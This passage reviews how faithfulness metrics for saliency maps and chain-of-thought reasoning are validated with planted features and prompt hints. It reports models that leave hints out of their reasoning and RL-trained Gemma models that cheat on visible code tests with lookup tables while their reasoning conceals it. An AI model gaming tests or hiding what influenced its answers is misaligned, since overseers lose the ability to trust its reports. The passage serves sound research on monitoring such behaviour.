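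Other bugs were harder to detect. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a model trained with the correct labels (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). They also asked 54 people whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median was 4 for a normal model, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants rejected the mislabelled model mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong, not because of the maps.

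Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a gap in the manipulation check. A model they trained on the birds and dogs was accurate with either the background or the animal alone. The 97% therefore shows that the model could rely on the background, but not that it ignored the animal. If it used both, a map that highlighted the dog would be partly right, but the test would count it as wrong. They also point out that cutting out a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, which still reveals the animal. Yang and Kim's check did test each part separately, but on images unlike the training data, which could have caused some of the fall in accuracy.

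Their solution was to make everything else useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. They then added a watermark, or another change such as blurring or noise, to every photograph with a positive label. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5 this is 50%, because the labels are random. A model that gets 95% of 200 test photographs right must be using the planted feature, since the chance of doing so by luck is negligible. The correct region includes everywhere the feature could have appeared, because a model can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

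Of 100 models, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution in their maps should have been inside the correct region, but no method did this consistently. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside the region, compared with 40% expected from a random map given the size of the regions. The methods also tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a user could easily misunderstand why a model had given a negative answer.

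The same design works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Because the labels were otherwise random, a model with over 97% accuracy had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 10.3% of the model's attention weights, which some researchers had been using as explanations, averaged over 11 training runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try an explanation method on a model with a known dependency before they rely on it for a real model.

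The drawback of this certainty is that a model trained on labels assigned by coin toss has nothing real to learn, whereas models in practice usually combine good evidence with bad. Zhou and colleagues also tried values of r above 0.5, which let the model use the birds as well, but then the planted feature no longer had a single correct share.

### The best method depends on the feature

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real task and added a shortcut to it. They enlarged sets of film reviews and online comments by 20%, using copies of real texts with special tokens inserted and the label set by those tokens. They tried three rules:

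- Single token: one token means positive and another means negative.
- Token in context: those tokens count only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

As a manipulation check, they tested models on texts whose labels followed the shortcut rule. Models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%. Models of the same design trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

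Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. These are some of the results on short film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence:

| Method and model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
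| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient size, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

On the LSTM, both methods looked excellent when tested only on single tokens. With two tokens to find, gradient size dropped to about 0.5, the score a method would get by always finding one and missing the other. Results also depended on how each token's long list of gradients was reduced to one score. Averaging the list instead of measuring its overall size cut precision on BERT from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45.

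A single planted feature therefore can't validate a method in general, and the same is probably true of chain-of-thought metrics. Bastings and colleagues' tokens also never appeared in the original data, which made the rule unambiguous but unlike most shortcuts a model would pick up by accident.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In all these experiments the researcher knew where the map should point, but people usually look at a saliency map to find a problem that nobody has noticed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who has to check a model that detects arthritis in X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model actually relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images.

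They call a signal spurious if it predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. They planted three such signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and tied each signal to one class. For example, every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class got the tag.

For the manipulation check, they took images without the signal that the model had not assigned to the tied class, and added the signal:

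spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the tied class

They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. This check is stronger than the one in the 2020 study, because the rest of the image still pointed to another class and the signal overrode it. It also gave them verified control models. They could now show both kinds of model an image with or without the signal, and they defined four measures of similarity:

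| Measure | First map | Second map | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known signal detection | Spurious model, image with signal | Ideal map showing only the signal | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without signal | Normal model, same image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with signal | Spurious model, same image | Low |
| False alarm against ground truth | Normal model, image with signal | Ideal map showing only the signal | Low |

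The first measure applies to a user who already suspects the tag and picks a tagged image to check. The second applies to the engineer, who has only ordinary images. If the two models' maps look alike on those images, the maps will give the engineer no reason for suspicion. The last two apply to a user who might blame the tag when the model ignores it.

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays and dogs, measured by SSIM. "False alarm" here is the version against ground truth:

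| Method | Detection, X-rays | False alarm, X-rays | Detection, dogs | False alarm, dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The detection scores, especially those for Guided Backpropagation, look encouraging only when read without the false-alarm scores. Guided Backpropagation also had the highest false-alarm scores, as one might expect, because it outlines edges and a tag has sharp ones. On the dog images, the gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag than when it relied on it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

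The blur was harder to detect. On the hand X-rays, detection scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so even a user who suspected the blur couldn't have confirmed it from the maps.

The cause-for-concern results are less clear. With the tag, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.75 on the X-rays, so its maps gave little sign of the problem. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues also read as a failure to reveal the problem. But by their own rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. The tag may not explain that difference, since maps from two normal models trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and Binder and colleagues showed that noise also lowers SSIM. Comparing maps from pairs of normal models would show how much of the difference came from the tag.

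Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept defined by the user's example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, though not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only for legitimate concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would examine, TCAV gave similar results for the spurious and normal models. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and it could reveal the tag only if the user tested a tagged image.

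They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. These are the median ratings for the spurious model:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
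| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants who saw TCAV explanations rejected the model. The explanations may have slightly lowered the other participants' ratings, since those who saw only predictions rated the model 4. But unwarned participants who saw influential training images also rated the normal model 3, so the lower ratings may reflect general caution rather than detection of the planted feature.

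Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged both the measures and the conclusion. In a toy task with a planted stripe, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known signal detection, where a perfect map scored 1.000. Integrated Gradients scored 0.877 in a similar task with a real network and the same kind of stripe. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM close to 0 between pairs of random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on factors such as the kind of image and how the maps are scaled. A noise baseline is therefore worth running in every new setting.

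They instead trained a classifier to judge from a single explanation whether a model was spurious or normal, and tested it on explanations from models not used in training. Given pure noise in place of explanations, the classifier scored 51%, close to guessing. Given Integrated Gradients maps for pictures of simple 3D shapes, with a small square as the planted signal, it identified spurious models 100% of the time, even when the images lacked the square and came from classes unrelated to it, where a person could see nothing wrong.

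The maps therefore contained information that people couldn't use. But Cardozo and colleagues trained each classifier on 70 models that relied on a particular signal and 70 that didn't, so it had learned how reliance on that signal changes a map. The engineer has only one model and no labelled examples. The classifiers' success shows that better tools might be possible, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people fail without help.

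### Requirements for later designs

A planted-feature test for a chain-of-thought metric has to meet the same four requirements. The first is that the planted feature must be verified to cause the model's output. Adding it should change the output, as in the spurious score, and nothing else should explain the output equally well, as Zhou and colleagues ensured by randomizing the labels. If a prompt contains a cue to the answer but the model would have given that answer without it, a chain of thought that leaves out the cue may be faithful.

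The second is a control model that receives the same input but doesn't use the feature. Without one, a metric could score well by reacting to the cue's presence in the prompt, much as Guided Backpropagation reacts to the edges of a tag. Researchers can make this comparison for chains of thought by using language models trained with hidden dependencies.

The third is a false-alarm rate, reported alongside the detection rate. Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a hidden cue, and a metric flags 90% of those and 50% of the others. It flags 9 models correctly and 45 wrongly, so only one in six of the flagged models relies on the cue, which the detection rate alone would not show.

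The fourth is a user or metric with no advance information about where to look. Hint verbalization checks for one cue that the experimenter has already named, so it corresponds to the warned condition of the user study. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the metric would expose an influence nobody thought of.

### A limit on common attribution methods

Experiments can cover only the features that researchers think of planting. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit for methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a baseline:

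Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the plain gradient does not.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly, for example whether the pixels of a watermark affect a diagnosis. It has two main assumptions:

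- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the user is testing for inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the feature's score to choose between two possible behaviours satisfies

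specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule gives a positive result when the model responds to the feature, and specificity is the rate at which it gives a negative result when the model doesn't. Both are worst-case rates over all the models allowed. No rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than guessing, and a coin toss achieves 0.5 for each.

An invented model with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does near 1. Compare three models, each with f(0) = 0:

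| Model | Behaviour near 1 | f(1) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Flat | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rises steeply through zero | 0 | 0 |
| C | Flat | 5 | 5 |

A and B have the same score but behave differently near 1, while A and C have different scores but behave identically there. The plain gradient gets all three right because it measures only the slope at 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds over a small enough range, though it can fail over larger ones.

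A worst-case result doesn't mean these methods fail on every trained network, so they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost all of them. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features together, proves a different limit that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

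The theorem doesn't apply directly to CC-SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument only to discrete features with more than a few possible values, and in CC-SHAP each token has only two, shown or hidden.

Their alternative is to query the model directly, changing the feature many times and recording the output. With ten watermark pixels and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The spurious score is a simple version of this. Both methods require the user to choose which feature to change, so neither would help the engineer who has never thought about the tag.

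## Hints in the prompt as planted causes

A hint in a prompt can serve the same purpose in testing a chain of thought as a watermark does in testing a saliency map. The experimenter adds the hint, so they know at least one cause that a faithful chain should reflect. Adding a hint also doesn't require training a model. As with the verbalization rate, the experimenter asks each question with and without the hint and keeps the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option. They then label a chain faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it doesn't.

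Researchers have mostly used these labels to judge models. Using them to judge metrics is riskier, because a metric can look good or bad only because the labels are wrong.

### Early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others contained worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if no chain mentions the feature, the comparison holds the reasoning roughly constant while the answer changes, so the answer can't depend on the reasoning alone. The reasoning is only roughly constant because a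 hint can change which arguments a model writes down without appearing in any of them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) applied the design to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and information from unauthorised access. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

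The experiment may be harder to run on newer models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic system card reporting that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and hardly at all in some settings. The post itself is more optimistic about the method.

### Did the hint cause the change?

A model that samples its words at random can change its answer with no hint at all. Suppose an experimenter asks a model 1,000 questions with four options each. On 600 of them the model always gives the same answer. On the other 400 it gives its favourite answer with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. If the experimenter asks everything twice without a hint, the two answers to an unsure question will differ with probability

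1 − (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.48

Now suppose the experimenter randomly picks one of the three options the model didn't choose the first time and labels it the hinted option, without showing the model a hint. A third of the model's changed answers will match that option, giving 400 × 0.48 ÷ 3 = 64 apparent switches to the hint.

With real hints, the experimenter might count 200 switches and find the hint mentioned in 50 of the chains, a verbalization rate of 25%. But about 64 of those switches would have happened anyway, so the hint caused only about 136. If all 50 mentions were in those 136 cases, the model disclosed the hint's influence in 37% of them. With a weaker hint and only 80 switches, four in five would have happened anyway, and most of the chains labelled unfaithful would have had no hint influence to disclose.

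METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) measured this effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without any hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong in the first run, it got 16 right in the second. In an earlier evaluation where the hint gave the correct answer, Anthropic would have counted a change like this as use of the hint.

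Anthropic's later research corrected for guessing by assuming that a guess is equally likely to be any option. METR objects that a model may have ruled some options out. Suppose its answer varies randomly between B and C, and the hint names C. Every random switch from B then goes to C, so a correction based on switches to A and D would subtract nothing.

Another option is to have the model always choose its most probable next word, as *Lie to Me* and Zaman and Srivastava did. This removes the randomness, but any new sentence in the prompt can still change the answer when two options were almost equally probable. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that a professor finds the question interesting, would show how often that happens.

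METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without a hint. A correct answer when the hint is given is then strong evidence that the model used the hint. The filter isn't perfect, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

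Cases where the hint doesn't change the answer can serve as an approximate control group. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, found that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases with a misleading hint, and that many models failed to mention the hint in these cases too. They call this hidden unfaithfulness, but a hint that didn't change the answer may have had no influence to disclose. If a metric gives chains that omit the hint the same low score whether or not the hint changed the answer, it is responding to the omission and not to the hint's influence.

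### Did the text mention it?

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, published in March 2026, Richard Young tested how much the result depends on who or what decides that a chain mentions the hint. He took 10,276 chains from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where the answer had moved to the hinted option, and labelled them in three ways:

- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% as faithful.
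- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the chains it didn't match, counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

The gap between the second and third methods depended heavily on the kind of hint. The last column is Cohen's κ, which measures agreement on individual chains. It is 0 if two methods agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

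| Hint | Keywords and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorised information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

(The keyword search's own rates for the five kinds of hint average about 82%, which doesn't match its overall 74.4%, so the table leaves them out.)

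Two methods can give similar rates and still disagree about individual chains. On the grading-code hints, the two rates differ by less than 3 points, but the methods gave different verdicts on 543 of 2,829 chains. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 when judged by keywords and a vote, but seventh when judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the disagreement about professor hints comes from one kind of chain of thought. The model notes that the professor suggested B, then writes that it has carefully analysed the chemistry and also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because it doesn't give the professor as a reason. Young considers both readings defensible.

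The stricter reading is better for validating a metric. The model's answer changed to B after the hint appeared, so if the hint caused the change, the model's claim to have reached B independently is misleading. But it's unclear how well Claude Sonnet 4 applied the stricter standard. Young had no human labels to compare with its judgments, and in one of his examples it accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of the metadata.

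A judge can also be unreliable despite high overall agreement with human annotations. Zaman and Srivastava used a smaller language model to detect mentions, and it agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time. Yet only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures are compatible if mentions are rare. Suppose 16 of 100 chains mention the hint, and the judge reports 14 mentions, of which 5 are real. It has made 9 false reports and missed 11 mentions, so it is right about 80 chains. A judge that never reported a mention would be right about 84. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

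Errors like these limit what a validation study can find. If half the chains are faithful and a random fifth of the labels are wrong, a metric that separates the two groups perfectly will have an AUROC of only 0.80. Systematic errors are worse, since they can favour a bad metric. For example, if the labels came from a keyword search, a metric that ran the same search would get the highest possible score.

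The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the judge reads. Many models produce a long private reasoning text and then a visible answer with a short explanation. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the visible answers.

### Is a silent chain unfaithful?

The argument for counting silence about the hint as unfaithful is that the hint changed the answer and a reader of the chain would never know. Barez and colleagues take this view when they require a faithful text to disclose all the relevant causes. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omission, since Chen and colleagues found that their unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones.

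Zaman and Srivastava argue that many silent chains are merely incomplete. They scored the silent chains with filler tokens as well as the unlearning metric. In many settings over 20% of the silent chains passed, and with one larger model up to 72% did. This shows that the answers depended on the text, but the text could still be misleading about why the model wrote it.

Their second argument uses repeated sampling. They generated 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

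faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the scores of two other small models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual marks, all three models' scores barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because more attempts shouldn't help a model that is truly unfaithful.

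This is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its chains on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. If it mentions the hint in 0.1% of chains, the chance is under 2%. The same process can therefore produce a rising curve or a flat one, depending on the base rate. A faithfulness metric also has to score a single chain, and sampling more chains doesn't make any one of them more complete. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't separate the two interpretations for individual cases.

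Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the hint's effect into a part that goes through the text and a part that bypasses it. The experimenter mixes prompts and chains from the two conditions and records the probability of the hinted answer. Suppose the hint names C and the results are these (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Chain of thought | P(C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
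| Without hint | Written without hint | 0.10 |
| With hint | Written without hint | 0.35 |
| Without hint | Written with hint | 0.70 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect, through the text, is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. In this example the hint works mostly by changing what the model writes.

For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint gave the answer in metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with visual marks. So these chains were not just decoration for an answer that was already settled. (Part of the indirect effect may be trivial, because a chain that ends by stating "C" will raise the probability of C whatever came before.)

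Suppose, though, that a model reads the professor's opinion and builds a one-sided case for C, and those arguments then lead it to answer C. The indirect effect is large, and the text contains the arguments that led to the answer, but it omits the professor's opinion, which is why the model argued for C. Both sides can accept this description, but they disagree about whether to call the result unfaithful.

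A validation study can avoid the dispute by labeling chains only for whether they omit a known cause. If the hint caused the switch, a chain that doesn't mention the hint omits a known cause, and a metric meant to detect omissions should give it a low score. A corruption metric is meant only to measure whether the answer depends on the text, so a high score for the same chain may be correct, and the experimenter can't count it as an error.

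### Hints that require written reasoning

Most hints in these experiments are very easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can answer A without writing any reasoning. METR tested whether models disclose hints more often when the hints take some work to use, with 131 hints of varying difficulty. In one, a note attached to a code change gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model has to count 54 characters and add. METR estimated how often each model could work out a hint with no written reasoning. It classed a hint as trivial if that rate was at least 99%, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three Anthropic hints it re-created were trivial for every model it tested.

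METR found only three plausibly unfaithful chains among 21,272 with hints that required written reasoning. Those three may be labelling errors, in which the model had actually solved the mathematics problem.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A chain passed if it either acknowledged the hint or showed every major step in working it out. In METR's illustration, the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. This chain passes even though the story about the dream is false. Under the stricter rule that the chain must acknowledge the hint, models were not reliably faithful even with difficult hints.

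METR's count may also have missed some unfaithful chains, because OpenAI's o3 judged the chains and METR reviewed by hand only the ones o3 had called unfaithful. METR also had to instruct the models firmly to use the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the firm instructions may have made the models mention hints more often than usual.

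Still, the difference between easy and difficult hints makes sense. A model that needs to write out a calculation to use a hint will probably show some of that calculation in its text, but whether it mentions a hint it can use immediately depends on its writing habits. A low verbalization rate on easy hints is therefore a poor predictor of what a model would reveal while planning something complicated. It is more relevant to influences that need no planning, such as flattery or bias against a job applicant.

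Easy hints supply plenty of unfaithful chains for validating a metric, but in nearly all of them the model leaves out something it could use without writing it down. Difficult hints would test a more important kind of unfaithfulness, but three doubtful cases are far too few to calculate a useful AUROC.

METR also built a detector to judge whether the model had used a hint, given the problem, the chain and the answer but not the hint itself. It caught 99.3% of the chains that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Even with trivial hints, it caught 99% on average. But the problems with hints were too hard for the model, while it could sometimes solve the problems without hints, so a detector that only picked up signs of difficulty might also do well. METR points out that the two groups had different kinds of prompt, and that in practice a monitor would have to distinguish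 between cases with the same kind of prompt.

### A metric tested with secret hints

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used hints to test a new metric. It compares the earlier steps that a model depends on with the steps that its argument needs. A second language model reads the chain and lists, for each step and for the answer, the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it. The researchers then hide some of the steps and measure how much the model's predictions shift, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the answer:

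- D₁ = the shift from hiding the steps the answer doesn't need
- D₂ = the further shift from hiding the steps it does need
- answer unfaithfulness = D₁ ÷ (D₁ + D₂)

If D₁ is 0.1 and D₂ is 1.9, the score is 5%. Summing the same quantities over all the steps and the answer gives a score for the whole chain.

To test the metric, Liu and colleagues gave models private information and told them not to mention it. In one condition an expert endorsed the model's own earlier answer, which should affect mainly the answer. In another, the prompt contained an outline of the model's earlier solution, which should affect the whole chain. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B, as percentages:

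| Questions | Score | No hint | Expert agrees | Outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole chain | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole chain | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

The pattern fits the predictions and is more informative than a single overall rise would be. But the expert endorsed an answer the model had already given, so a change of answer could not show that the model used the endorsement. The model might have solved the problem again and ignored the expert. The only sign of influence is the change in the score, and the score is what is being tested.

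A third condition comes closer to a manipulation check. The expert said the model's earlier answer was wrong, and Liu and colleagues kept only the cases where the model changed it. For Ministral 3 8B, answer unfaithfulness rose clearly, from 14.8% to 32.6%. For Qwen3-30B on MATH, it rose from 0.8% to 1.3%, with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.9 points, so that difference may be noise.

There was also no control in which the private information was irrelevant, so the scores may have risen because an instruction to keep a secret makes a model write differently. The metric is sensitive to the form of the writing. When Liu and colleagues let Qwen3-30B write freely on MATH instead of in numbered steps with fixed headings, its answer score without any hint rose from 3.1% to 9.2%, a larger change than the expert had produced. Changing the model that maps the argument mattered much less, since three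 models gave answer scores between 2.7% and 2.8% on the same chains.

A more basic difficulty with the formula is that D₁ and D₂ both measure dependence on earlier steps while the prompt stays in place. If the prompt contains the expert's remark, a model that copied the expert's answer and ignored all its own steps would have D₁ = D₂ = 0, and therefore no score. The metric can detect a hint only if the hint changes how the model uses its own text. Liu and colleagues say that more direct tests of faithfulness are still needed.

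### A metric that ranked two models backwards

Jia and colleagues also relied on hints when they compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A panel of four language models judged that Qwen acknowledged the hints more often, so a good metric was supposed to rank it higher. These are two of the necessity measures they tested:

- KL-Nec is the KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with the chain visible and with the chain hidden.
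- Grad-Nec is the chain's share of the total gradient. It adds up how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token of the chain, and divides by the same sum over the prompt, chain and answer.

A higher score on either Grad-Nec or KL-Nec is meant to show that the model needs its chain of thought. Qwen scored higher on Grad-Nec, while DeepSeek scored higher on KL-Nec. Both differences were statistically significant, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence about either metric.

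Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and can't be relied on alone. Another possible explanation is that Qwen could follow an easy hint without writing anything, so hiding the chain hardly changed its answer, even when the chain openly said that the model had followed the hint. In that case, KL-Nec correctly scored the text as unnecessary, and the mistake was to expect necessity and verbalization to go together. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

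They also found a problem with a related measure, the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without access to the prompt. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the divergence depends strongly on exactly how certain the model is, so it may not reflect reliance on the prompt. They therefore prefer the gradient measures, though they describe all their metrics as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

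Their most useful test cases are models they trained to repair code. Versions of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters received faulty programs and some visible tests, and earned a reward for passing those tests. The models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table that returns the expected result for each visible test. The smaller model eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Because the lookup table is visible in the code, confirming the cause doesn't require resampling answers.

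After ordinary reinforcement learning, the reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table. In one example, the reasoning covered handling empty input and invalid dimensions, but the code that followed was a list of memorised answers. Jia and colleagues also tried four training methods designed to make the answer depend more on the chain and less directly on the prompt. With three of them, the lookup table appeared in the reasoning much more often. With the fourth, Gradient Mask, it appeared no more often than before, and the models still cheated under all four methods.

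This gives five versions of the same model, three relatively open about the hint and two silent about it. Grad-DE, the prompt's share of the gradient, was lower for the three open versions, as it should be if it measures how far the answer bypasses the chain of thought. An unrelated metric would have a one in ten chance of being lowest for those three. The larger model showed a similar pattern.

However, the training methods were meant to weaken the direct path from prompt to answer, which Grad-DE also measures, so training may have lowered the Grad-DE score whether or not the chains became more faithful. Gradient Mask partly answers this objection, since it targets the same path but changed neither the score nor how often the chains failed to mention the hint. Jia and colleagues also report averages for whole models, so it remains unknown whether Grad-DE could identify which of a single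 model's chains omit the hint.

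## Edited facts and matched pairs of explanations

In a hint test, the experimenter has to decide whether a chain of thought that never mentions the hint is unfaithful or only incomplete. Matched pairs avoid this decision because the experimenter only needs to know which of two explanations is more faithful. The experimenter prepares both explanations for the same question and answer, then checks whether the metric scores the more faithful one higher.

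### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity to compare metrics for a simpler kind of explanation, a list of scores showing how much each word mattered to a text classifier. For a metric F and a pair of explanations u and v, it is

D(F) = P(F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v)

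Diagnosticity resembles AUROC, except that AUROC compares every faithful text with every unfaithful one. If the six invented chains in the first section were paired by question as A and D, B and E, and C and F, the metric would rank all three pairs correctly. Its diagnosticity would be 1, although its AUROC is 0.89. No single threshold would separate the faithful chains from the unfaithful ones, because C, which is faithful, scores 0.4 and D, which is unfaithful, scores 0.6.

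Chan and colleagues describe a paradox in building such pairs, since the experimenter has to know which explanation is more faithful while researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. They settled for pairs in which one explanation, from a standard method such as Integrated Gradients, was very likely to be more faithful than the other, which gave every word a random score. They proved that if each pair has less than an ε chance of being reversed, the measured diagnosticity is off by less than ε. For example, if a metric picks the more faithful explanation 80% of the time and a tenth of the pairs are reversed, the experimenter will measure a diagnosticity of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

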